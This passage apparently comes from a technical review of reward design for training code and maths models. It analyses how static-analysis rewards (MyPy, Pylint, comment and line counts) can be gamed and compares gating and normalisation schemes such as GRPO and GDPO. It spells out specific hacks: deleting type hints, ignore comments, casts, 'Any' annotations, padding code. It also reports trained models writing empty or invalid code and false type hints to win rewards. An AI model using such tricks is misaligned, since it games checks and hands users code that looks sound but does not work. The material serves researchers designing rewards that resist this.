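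If the reward is for having no errors, a model can remove an error by deleting the type hints that revealed it, because MyPy by default skips the body of any function that has no hints. For example, if a function without hints adds a list to text, MyPy reports nothing until the programmer adds hints. MyPy's *Common issues and solutions* gives a similar example. According to MyPy's *Getting started*, this behaviour is deliberate and lets a team add hints to an old program gradually. A model can also keep the hints and silence the checker with a comment, using `# type: ignore` for one line or `# mypy: ignore-errors` at the top of a file for the whole file.

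Strict mode requires hints on every function, so deleting them no longer helps. It also reports functions that return an `Any` value but declare a more specific return type, which is why the third version needs `Any` in both places. But strict mode doesn't turn on `--disallow-any-explicit`, the flag that rejects a written `Any`. According to MyPy's command-line documentation, strict mode catches type errors only if the programmer hasn't used ignore comments or casts. A cast makes the checker treat a value as another type but changes nothing when the program runs. Strict mode warns about unnecessary ignore comments, but the one in the table hides a real error, so it triggers no warning.

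A designer can close most of these gaps by turning on the extra flag, deleting all comments before MyPy runs and rejecting casts. Even then, a model can put accurate hints on a function that does nothing. The stub from the booking example would pass MyPy if its return type were `list[str]` and it returned an empty list, so only tests can catch it.

### Comments, Pylint scores and line counts

A comment count is even easier to satisfy. If each comment line earns 0.05, up to 0.25, five lines containing only `#` earn the full amount. This bonus can also work against a MyPy reward, because `# mypy: ignore-errors` is a comment line, so the model would earn 0.05 for switching the checker off.

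Pylint's score depends on the length of the program. By default it is

$$10 - 10 \times \frac{5 \times \text{errors} + \text{warnings} + \text{refactoring messages} + \text{style messages}}{\text{statements}}$$

A program of ten statements with one error and two warnings scores 3 out of 10 in Pylint. If a model adds 30 harmless statements without fixing any of the faults, the score rises to 8.25. A model can also turn off individual checks with special comments. Pylint does little type checking, so the broken `label` function can score 10 once the file and the function each have a description at the top.

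A model rewarded for using fewer lines can join statements with semicolons, nest one expression inside another, or remove checks on unusual input that the tests don't cover. Counting statements instead of lines eliminates the gain from semicolons, but the model still gains by removing checks.

Models may not need encouragement to write less code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of generated code, cites one finding that code from AI agents was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source Python projects. But another study in the review found that models' solutions to standard problems tended to be shorter and more complicated than the reference solutions, so a brevity bonus would be counterproductive on tasks like those.

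### Training a model to satisfy MyPy

These loopholes all follow from how the tools work, but a model won't necessarily find them in training. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of what happens when a model trains on MyPy's results.

Their method, REAL, gives a quality reward of 1 if a detector finds no fault in the program and 0 if it finds any. For ordinary programming problems the detector is MyPy. One of the errors in their example is a missing return type, so they evidently set MyPy to report missing hints. The functional reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The total is

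$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

unless the program can't run, in which case it earns −1. The paper's overview of the method averages the two rewards, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$.

Yao and colleagues added the tests because rewarding quality alone had failed in early experiments on PurpleLLaMA, a set of secure-coding tasks. The model learned to write empty code or only comments, which earned the best quality scores but did nothing. They don't report how often this happened.

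They later compared the rewards on APPS+, a collection of programming problems with 2,038 for training and 519 for testing. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct with PPO. The table gives the share of test problems for which the smallest and largest models wrote programs that passed each check.

| Model and reward | Passes the tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
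| Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| Tests and MyPy | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion, before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and MyPy | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

After training with MyPy as the only reward, the small model wrote programs that passed MyPy for 518 of 519 problems, but only 23 of them worked. The large model's accuracy dropped far less, with 293 problems solved instead of 306. The 3-billion-parameter model was in between, with the share of problems it solved falling from 49.9% to 46.6%.

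Yao and colleagues don't describe the small model's failed programs on APPS+, so it's unclear how many were empty. The reward gives both an empty file and a working, annotated solution a score of 1, so the policy may have drifted towards whichever clean program was closest to what it already wrote. For a model that solves most problems, that could be its usual solution with type hints added, but a model that fails four times in five has fewer working solutions to add hints to.

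**The case for adding a quality term.** Training on tests alone did not improve the type hints, and the share of clean programs fell slightly at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Adding MyPy to the reward raised that share above 92% at every size. At 7 billion parameters, correctness was 66.7% with either reward. At 0.5 billion, the model trained on the combined reward did better on the tests than the one trained on tests alone.

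Simpler methods did less well. When Yao and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter model to write maintainable code, the share of clean programs rose only from 15.8% to 23.1%. Training it to imitate clean solutions raised the share to 86.9% but lowered the share that passed the tests to 52.6%.

Leaving quality out of the reward can also do harm. On a set of database tasks, Yao and colleagues used a detector for SQL injection, a fault that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Before training, 88.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs were free of this fault. The share fell to 5.9% after training with a reward based only on tests, but was 100% when the reward also included the detector.

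The quality term was safe only because the reward also included tests. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an empty program earns 0.5 if the grader counts it as runnable, the same as a program that passes every test but lacks one hint. The penalty for crashing makes an honest attempt riskier. If a well-annotated attempt crashes 10% of the time, it must pass more than a third of the tests when it runs to earn more on average than the empty program. Giving credit for each test passed probably helped, since an attempt can reach that threshold without solving the whole problem.

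Correctness fell on some tasks. On SecCodePLT+, a set of security problems, the 0.5-billion-parameter model passed the tests 73.2% of the time after training on tests alone and 58.5% after training on both rewards. The drop was only 2.4 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The same detector supplied the reward and the final quality score, so a program full of `Any`, or with an ignore comment on every faulty line, could count as clean in both. Yao and colleagues don't report how often the model did either. The 92.3% figure therefore shows that the model learned to satisfy their MyPy settings, but it doesn't measure how informative the type hints were.

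In an example from the database tasks, the small model first learned to write safe queries with the wrong logic and later corrected the logic. The quality term saturated first and did no visible harm. However, this run used PPO, and the same summed reward might behave worse under GRPO, because the quality term alone would determine a group's update whenever every attempt in the group failed the tests.

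### Perfect scores for empty or invalid code

*PurpCode* (2025), which trained a model to write secure code, reports a result similar to the empty programs in Yao and colleagues' early runs. With a reward of 1 for passing every check and 0 otherwise, models learned that writing no code is always secure. To prevent this, *PurpCode* gives the full reward only to a response that contains code and has no security fault, and 0.8 to a refusal without code. Refusals still get some reward because the model has to refuse malicious requests, and because refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

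This makes good code score higher than no code, but 0.8 is still a high reward for no code. If insecure code earns 0, a model whose code is secure less than 80% of the time earns more on average by refusing, unless another part of training penalises refusals of legitimate tasks.

Code that isn't valid Python can also earn the full security reward. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.6 for function and 0.4 for security, measured with Bandit, which checks Python code for risky patterns. In a pilot with 20 prompts, Bandit found no problems in any program from any version of the model, but only 15% of one version's programs were valid Python, down from 45% before reinforcement learning.

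Sijwali and Saha saw the same pattern when they compared existing models on a larger set of problems. StarCoder2-7B passed all the tests on 1.3% of the problems and produced clean code on 99.7%, while DeepSeek-6.7B passed on 14.3% and produced clean code on 96.3%. Ranking the two models by security findings alone would therefore favour StarCoder2-7B, despite its much lower pass rate.

Their functional reward also has a loophole. It gives 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Higher scores require passing tests. A program that only prints 0 therefore earns a total reward of at least 0.76 out of 1. The model apparently did not exploit this, since very few of its programs passed even one test and the average reward stayed near 0.4, about what the security term gives alone.

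Other quality measures also reward missing code. Kadam cites a study in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a common formula based on a program's size and complexity. A plain count of faults would also favour shorter programs, since each extra line could contain a mistake.

### Pylint as a reward for diffusion models

Researchers have also trained on an analyser's score alone without such a collapse. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and the 7-billion-parameter Dream-Coder, using a method like GRPO with ten completions per prompt. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes instead of writing from left to right.

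They compared five rewards:

- tests: the share of unit tests passed
- format: 1 if a program can extract any code from the output
- syntax: 1 if the code is valid Python
- Pylint: the Pylint score divided by 10, given only to valid Python
- similarity: how closely the code resembles a reference solution

In the final evaluation, each model wrote three solutions to every problem, and a problem counted as solved only if all three passed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short functions to write, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems.

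| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |
| Format + tests | 48.0 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 8.7 |
| Format + syntax + tests | 53.0 | 10.7 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
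| Format + syntax + Pylint + tests | 54.1 | 10.8 | 70.3 | 3.9 |
| Format + syntax + similarity + tests | 49.6 | 8.4 | 70.9 | 9.3 |
| All five | 53.9 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 11.1 |

Ouyang and colleagues emphasise the first column, where replacing tests with Pylint raised DiffuCoder's score from 53.9 to 67.1. DiffuCoder gained only 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.9 on MBPP, another set of short problems. Dream-Coder gained only 1.8 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench, where the three other rewards that don't run the code did better than Pylint.

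Even the large gain, from 53.9 to 67.1, may have little to do with what Pylint checks. The 53.9 is the score of a model trained on tests, not of the model before training. DiffuCoder scored 65.2 when rewarded only for producing extractable code. So either the run on tests went badly, or much of the benefit came from something that Pylint and the format check have in common. Ouyang and colleagues trained on hard problems, where most attempts failed the tests, so the test reward gave the model little to learn from.

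The Pylint run also had some protection against empty output. Pylint ran only after the grader had extracted the code and confirmed that it was valid, so an output with no code couldn't earn the reward. A KL penalty and a single pass through the data limited how far training could move the model. This design may have made the behaviour that Yao and colleagues saw harder to reach, but it doesn't rule it out, because a file with one trivial statement would still have passed the checks.

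Every combination of rewards lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score, from 14.9 to between 8.4 and 10.8, but most combinations raised Dream-Coder's. Dream-Coder scored 3.6 after training on tests alone and 11.1 with all five rewards. Adding the Pylint reward to those for format, syntax and tests removed nearly all of the gain, but adding the similarity reward as well restored it.

During training, the format and syntax rewards rose quickly and levelled off, while the test reward stayed low and noisy. Each extra term raised the total reward, with most of the increase coming from the easy terms. Ouyang and colleagues call this a potential *reward dominance* effect and warn that a model can raise a combined reward by satisfying its easy terms without writing more correct code.

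The reward curves support the warning, but the format term's dominance doesn't fully explain the scores. The run rewarded for both format and tests scored 8.9 on LiveCodeBench, worse than either term alone. If the format term had dominated, that run should have scored close to the 14.0 of the run on format alone. The two terms may have interfered with each other in some other way. The results may also vary a lot between runs, which Ouyang and colleagues can't rule out because they used a single random seed. The pattern also depended on the training problems, since a combined reward gave DiffuCoder its best LiveCodeBench score, 16.2, when it trained on problems of medium difficulty.

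Speed is a weaker reason to use analysers. Replacing the tests with Pylint cut each DiffuCoder rollout, the step that generates and scores completions, from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds, a reduction of less than a tenth. It also removed the only reward that checks whether the program works.

In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) traced each fault that the linter Ruff found to the tokens that caused it and applied the penalty there, so an unused import would lower the reward only for the import. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a weighted sum of syntax, Ruff, test and other reward terms went from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP. They didn't train a version without the Ruff term, so its share of the gain is unknown. They also name length bias in the rewards as a problem for future work.

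### A gain in quality that people could see

The experiments with MyPy and Pylint leave open whether the trained models write code that programmers prefer. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, asked people. They built a library that combines MyPy, Pylint, Bandit and other analysers with checks of their own, and gives each fault a weight from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical problem. If $W$ is the sum of the weights, the quality reward is

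$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

One low-severity fault, with a weight of 1, halved the score. The total reward was 0.2 for format, 0.3 for the share of tests passed and 0.5 for quality. Another model wrote the 200 problems used, because standard benchmark problems left too little room for differences in quality. Most of the 200 came with clumsy starting code to improve.

These weights are far from meeting the dominance condition. Under the formula, an empty but well-formed code block earns 0.7, more than the 0.67 earned by a correct program with two low-severity faults, which has a quality score of 0.33. Even so, there was no collapse like the one in Yao and colleagues' early runs. The table compares models trained with the quality reward with controls trained without it, on held-out problems.

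| Model | Quality, without and with the reward | Share of tests passed, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.766 and 0.878 | 0.567 and 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.859 and 0.894 | 0.601 and 0.609 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.791 and 0.864 | 0.305 and 0.217 |

The two larger models, Qwen and Llama, passed at least as many tests with the quality reward as without it. OLMo passed fewer, although Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that the quality reward caused no loss of correctness. A possible reason is that a typical attempt by OLMo, the weakest model, earned slightly less than an empty block would. If the format is perfect, OLMo's control scores correspond to a total reward of 0.69, while Qwen's and Llama's correspond to about 0.75 and 0.81, which are more than an empty block earns. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation, and Robeyns and Aitchison don't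 report that OLMo wrote empty programs.

To check for reward hacking, the researchers showed raters, whom they describe as experts, pairs of Qwen's solutions, one from the model trained with the quality reward and one from the control. The raters didn't know which was which and saw each pair in random order. They chose the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that the reward improved something people value and not just the analysers' score.

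The evidence is also limited to one 3-billion-parameter model and to first impressions. Raters clicked on the snippet they thought was of higher quality, and nobody measured whether the code was easier to change later. People also don't always agree with analysers. In another study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of code revisions that had satisfied the analyser CodeQL.

The sample programs show both real improvements and empty ones. In one, the quality-trained model left out an unused import, added type hints and dealt with empty input at the start. In another, it wrote a function whose hints promise a whole number:

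```python
def solution(numbers: List[int]) -> int:
```

When the product of the numbers gets too large, the function returns the text "Overflow", so its return type hint is false, and a programmer who relied on it would write code that fails. A reward that only counted hints would give this signature full marks. MyPy would report the mismatch, but in this reward that could only lower the quality score, and adding the hints may still have been worthwhile if leaving them out lowered the score more. The same program also imports the `math` module and never uses it.

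The quality-trained models also wrote shorter code on average than the controls. Robeyns and Aitchison count this as a benefit, since shorter code takes less compute to generate. Some of the reduction may come from the scoring rule, which adds up faults without dividing by program length. The raters' preference suggests that Qwen's shorter code didn't leave out anything they wanted.

### The missing experiment on type hints

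No published run seems to have tested a bonus for type hints, comments or fewer lines of code on its own. Yao and colleagues rewarded a clean MyPy result, which depends on much more than whether type hints are present, and Robeyns and Aitchison combined missing hints with dozens of other faults in one score. A designer who adds one of these bonuses therefore has to extrapolate from related rewards, which behaved differently from one another.

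In both Yao and colleagues' work and *PurpCode*, models learned to write no code when their reward came only from an analyser. At least one trained model has written a type hint that its own code contradicts. Models might also fill a signature with `Any`, delete hints to avoid MyPy errors, add ignore comments or pad a program to raise its Pylint score. These are only predictions, but they are plausible because each trick takes a few tokens and is common in the public code that models learn from. Using `Any` would almost certainly raise a reward that simply counts hints, since `Any` is compatible with every type.

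The experiment would take little compute. It would train the same small model in two ways, once with a reward for passing tests and once with a reward for passing tests plus a count of type hints, using several random seeds for each. MyPy can report how many expressions in a program have the type `Any`. If that number rose along with the share of code that has hints, the model would be earning the bonus with hints that give readers no information about the types.

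## Combining the terms: weights, gating and separate normalisation

A designer can leave a bonus out, give it a small weight, add it only when the answer is correct (gating), convert the bonus and the correctness reward into separate advantages before adding them (separate normalisation), or change the bonus's weight during training. The table compares three of these choices with the unweighted sum, using the four programs from the booking example.

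| Completion | Unweighted sum | Bonuses weighted 0.1 | Bonuses gated | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, no hints | −0.34 | +0.89 | +0.61 | −0.77 |
| B: annotated stub | +0.74 | −0.83 | −0.97 | +1.67 |
| C: correct, annotated | +1.08 | +1.09 | +1.33 | +1.23 |
| D: wrong, no hints | −1.48 | −1.15 | −0.97 | −2.13 |

Using either a small weight or a gate ranks the two correct programs above the stub. Separate normalisation alone ranks the stub first, above even the annotated correct program.

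### Leaving a term out

A bonus is unnecessary when something else can supply the feature it rewards. A formatter can tidy code after the model has written it, and a better prompt or extractor can often solve a parsing problem.

Pradipta's bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, gives some evidence that models do worse when the reward sums more terms. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K problems, using six completions per prompt and five runs for each of three rewards.

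| Terms and weights | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.8, format 0.2 | 48.4% | 287 |
| Accuracy 0.8, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05 | 22.8% | 412 |
| Accuracy 0.7, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05, step words 0.1 | 29.9% | 385 |

Pradipta concludes that simple rewards work better, but the five-term reward did better than the four-term one, so the number of terms can't be the whole explanation. The length term is a more likely cause. Pradipta based it on Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward, but the formula in the thesis gives longer answers a higher reward, up to 500 tokens, whether they are right or wrong. Three of the five runs with the four-term reward collapsed, and Pradipta found that the models had learned to write long answers with little content.

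The weights looked safe because, under the four-term reward, a correct answer in the right format earned at least 0.93 and a wrong one at most 0.09. But when all six completions were wrong, the length term could produce large advantages despite its weight of 0.1. Pradipta didn't test the reward without the length term, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The thesis also covers only one small model and one set of school problems.

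The last reward gave credit for words such as "First" and "Next". Nearly every answer then contained them, compared with 64.9% under the two-term reward, but accuracy was 18.5 points lower.

### Small weights

Under GRPO, a small weight on a bonus stops protecting correctness when every attempt in a group fails, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested how much damage this can do.

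Wang trained agents based on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, the agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and earned a reward of 10 for finishing a task. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and earned a small bonus if this prediction was more accurate than the previous one. The bonuses over a whole task could total at most the weight given to them.

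Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. In the collapsed runs, the agents almost always made correct predictions but no longer finished their tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of training without the bonus.

The effect was probably stronger than it would be on single-answer problems. Wang's trainer calculated the standard deviation over every step of four attempts, up to about 200 samples, and an outlier in a pool that large can have a much larger advantage. The advantages reached 7 to 9, whereas the maximum for four completions scored once each is 1.73. Even so, the experiment shows that a small enough weight doesn't by itself make a bonus harmless under GRPO.

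### Gating on correctness

With gating, the reward is

$$r = c \left( w + \sum_k w_k b_k \right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the stub and the wrong program D both earn zero, so the stub gains nothing from its hints or its brevity.

Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. They recommend a correctness filter for writing, translating and repairing code, where a program can test the result. Posterior-GRPO (2025), one of the designs they describe, rewards the quality of the model's reasoning only when the resulting code runs successfully. For tasks without an automatic test, such as completing a fragment of code, they recommend putting the rewards on a common scale and adding them. They drew this advice from published designs and didn't measure how much the filter helps.

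A gated reward gives no signal in a group with no correct answer. This is an advantage for brevity, type hints and linter scores, because a stub could otherwise score highest in such a group. But gating defeats the purpose of a format bonus, which is to help a model that rarely produces an answer the grader can read.

Even when every response in a group fails, a layered reward can teach the model to write answers that a program can extract. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters to check their reasoning with formal logic. In their reward, responses that time out, repeat themselves endlessly or contain no extractable answer receive fixed penalties. Among the rest, wrong answers lose a fixed amount, and the length term applies only to correct ones.

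Gating also ranks correct answers by style. In Gwak and Ritter's training, an answer that matched the majority earned at least 0.95 and one that did not earned −1, so their gated bonus could never rank a non-matching answer above a matching one. But when every answer matched, normalisation cancelled the bonus's weight, as it does when every answer fails. If eight programs all pass their tests and only one lacks type hints, that program has an advantage of −2.65.

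Even a gated bonus can lower the success rate, because a model can give up some accuracy to earn the bonus more often. Suppose annotated 40-line programs pass 60% of the time and plain ones 80%. With gated bonuses at full weight, the annotated programs earn $0.6 \times 3.2 = 1.92$ on average and the plain ones $0.8 \times 2.2 = 1.76$, so training favours the less reliable programs. At a weight of 0.1, the plain programs earn more, 0.90 against 0.73. A designer therefore needs small weights as well as a gate.

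When a reward counts only if a condition is met, the condition takes priority over that reward. Pradipta's rewards were zero for any answer in the wrong format, even a correct one, which put format above correctness. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write image captions and counted a score for writing quality only when the caption's length was close enough to that of a reference caption. This suits captions, where very short and very long texts are both a problem, but the same gate on a maths reward would give nothing to a correct solution that needed more space.

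### How separate normalisation works

In January 2026, NVIDIA researchers, several of whom had also worked on DLER, published the best-known form of separate normalisation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward term within the group and then add the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

GDPO then subtracts the mean of these advantages over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger. Some runs failed to converge without this step.

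GDPO addresses a loss of information in GRPO. Suppose there are two completions and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (here the standard deviation divides by one less than the group size). It gives the same advantages when the totals are 0 and 2, although the better completion has then earned both rewards. GDPO doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and +1.41. Ye and colleagues make a similar point about continuous rewards, where GRPO can't distinguish two completions with the same total, however much their individual scores differ.

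GDPO doesn't always separate them either. If one completion is correct but has no tags and the other is wrong but has them, the correctness term gives +0.71 and −0.71, the format term gives the reverse, and both completions end up at zero. The terms also cancel in a three-completion example from Liu and colleagues, where the first two completions earn one reward and the third earns the other. They state that GDPO gives nonzero advantages here, but that is true only of each term before GDPO adds them.

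In larger groups, the term with the more lopsided results has more influence. If a share $p$ of the completions earns a pass-or-fail reward, normalisation puts them above the rest by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

When a pass-or-fail reward is divided by its standard deviation within a group of sampled answers, the gap between answers that earn it and answers that don't is 2 if half earn it and 4.13 if only one in sixteen does. A rare correct answer is therefore strongly reinforced, which helps on hard problems. But the gap is also 4.13 when fifteen in sixteen earn the reward, so an answer that is unusual in missing a format tag is penalised just as strongly.

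The stub wins in the booking example because normalisation gives all the terms that vary a similar scale. Compared with program A, the stub loses 2 on the tests but gains 2 on the hints and 2.44 on brevity.

The same rescaling removes any weights written into the reward functions. In Brown's script, for example, correctness would lose its fourfold advantage over each bonus under GDPO with default weights, and the three functions that reward tags could together outweigh it. The weights therefore have to multiply the terms after normalisation.

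### What the GDPO experiments found

For maths, Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dipped. The correctness reward later recovered further under GDPO and kept rising, but under GRPO it began to fall after about 400 steps.

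Liu and colleagues next reduced the weight of the length reward for the 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded 4,000 tokens. The model clearly began to write more long answers to AIME problems only when the weight was reduced to 0.25. They explain that a model will often maximise a much easier reward first, whatever that reward's weight.

Gating had a larger effect. The table compares the plain length reward with a version given only for correct answers, both at full weight.

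| Training of the 7-billion-parameter R1 model | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, plain | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO, plain | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

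Under the plain reward, a wrong answer within the length limit and a correct answer over it both earn 1. The gate removes the wrong answer's point, so the model gains less by cutting its reasoning short on hard problems, and many more answers exceed the limit. A designer who needs a firm limit could use a cut-off like DLER's.

With the gate, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all five maths tests and had fewer overlong answers. The 2.3-point gain over the original model on AIME is less certain, since it amounts to less than one of the test's 30 problems.

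Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 coding problems. The first reward was the share of tests passed, and the second was a gated length reward. Some runs added a third reward of 1 for any program that ran without errors. The table gives simple averages over four sets of test problems.

| Rewards and method | Tests passed | Answers over 4,000 tokens | Programs with errors |
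|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| Two rewards, GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two rewards, GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three rewards, GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three rewards, GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

The third reward wasn't gated, so a program that ran cleanly could earn it even if it printed the wrong output. When this reward was added, models wrote fewer programs that crashed, but under GDPO the share of tests passed fell by 1.4 points and ended almost level with GRPO. With three rewards, GDPO's clearest advantage was on length and errors.

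In the best-replicated comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call external tools, with five runs per method. GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, with 80.7% of responses in the correct format, while GRPO averaged 30.2% and 76.3%. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% and no responses had the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format reward may have been too weak without the division. Removing the division keeps small bonuses from interfering with the task, but it can also make a necessary bonus too weak.

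Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) also report a gain in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images, and the models trained with GDPO were 2% more accurate on average than those trained with GRPO.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, had less success with a similar method on a search agent. Verma normalised five terms separately in four versions, and none did better than a single reward with a correctness gate. Verma's explanation is that the terms overlapped, because an agent that searched more also tended to support its answers better and cost more, and that the gate had already set the right priority. This is weak evidence against GDPO, because the method is not NVIDIA's, as Verma notes, and two of the four versions crashed or ran out of memory.

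### Nearly saturated terms

Separate normalisation can greatly exaggerate the penalty for a rare format error. If a group of sixteen has eight correct answers, and one of these is the only completion without tags, that answer's normalised scores are about −3.87 for format and +1 for correctness. With equal weights, its total is −2.87, while the wrong answers, which all have tags, total −0.74. The update therefore pushes down a correct answer almost four times as hard as a wrong one. GRPO would give both −0.88, which is also unhelpful but less severe.

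Small differences in a continuous score cause a similar problem. If seven of eight programs have a Pylint score of 9.00 and the eighth has 9.01, the 0.01 difference becomes an advantage of 2.65. GRPO magnifies such differences only when nothing else in the group varies much, but GDPO does so in every group. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small reward spread makes GRPO's updates noisier. The proof covers a single reward, but GDPO performs the same division for each term.

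The most direct critique of GDPO so far concerns this weakness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, give an example in which GDPO ranks a less correct completion higher because of a format term that is nearly saturated. Their method, SA-MRPO, shrinks a term's weight as its average approaches the maximum:

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k (1 - s_k)^\gamma$$

Here $s_k$ is the term's average reward over the batch, as a fraction of its range, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. If the whole batch resembled the group of sixteen, $\gamma = 1$ would give format a weight of 0.0625 and correctness 0.5. The correct answer without tags would then total +0.26 and the wrong answers −0.48.

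Wang and colleagues tested it on the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, with one reward for correct answers and another that fell to zero at 2,048 tokens. They compared it with several other recent variants. DVAO and SAW set the weights according to how much each reward varies, GD²PO reduces conflicts between the terms, and an adapted version of Focal Reward also estimates saturation. The table shows accuracy averaged over four maths tests.

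| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3% | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

Only SA-MRPO scored above the original model. Training probably hurt performance more than the table suggests, because the tests cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens, which lowers the original model's score most. SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is also uncertain, since each method had only two or three runs and their results varied by about 2 points. The length reward also went to wrong answers, so the table mostly shows how much damage an ungated length reward can do under many methods.

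On code, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four problem sets, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, but its programs had errors at least as often on all four.

SA-MRPO also has no built-in priority for correctness. If a model solves 90% of its training problems and adds type hints to 30% of function parameters and return values, equal starting weights and $\gamma = 1$ give the type-hint reward seven times the weight of the test reward. The method suits a hard main task with easy bonuses, but it could weight a bonus above the main task when the bonus is harder to earn.

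*CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for correlations between rewards. When combined with GDPO, it only multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so three overlapping format rewards still count three times.

### Weights and gates after separate normalisation

Separate normalisation applies the weights after normalising each term, so unlike in GRPO, they still limit the bonuses when every answer in a group fails. This benefit doesn't depend on how well the method distinguishes reward combinations. With a weight of 0.1 for each bonus, the four programs in the booking example have advantages of +0.82, −0.73, +1.02 and −1.11 before batch scaling, so both correct programs, A and C, are well ahead of the stub. If A and C also failed, the stub's advantage would be +0.27, compared with +1.46 under GRPO.

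This also changes how often a serious attempt must succeed to be worth making. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a group of four stubs and four annotated attempts. It assumes a large batch, so that this group's results don't affect the final scaling.

| Weight on each bonus | Threshold with GRPO | Threshold with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | No success rate is enough |
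| 0.1 | 27% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 0.7% |

At full weight, even attempts that always succeed only tie with the stubs. At lower weights, the success rate needed to tie falls roughly in line with the weight. Liu and colleagues tried no length weight below 0.25, so their experiments don't test this range.

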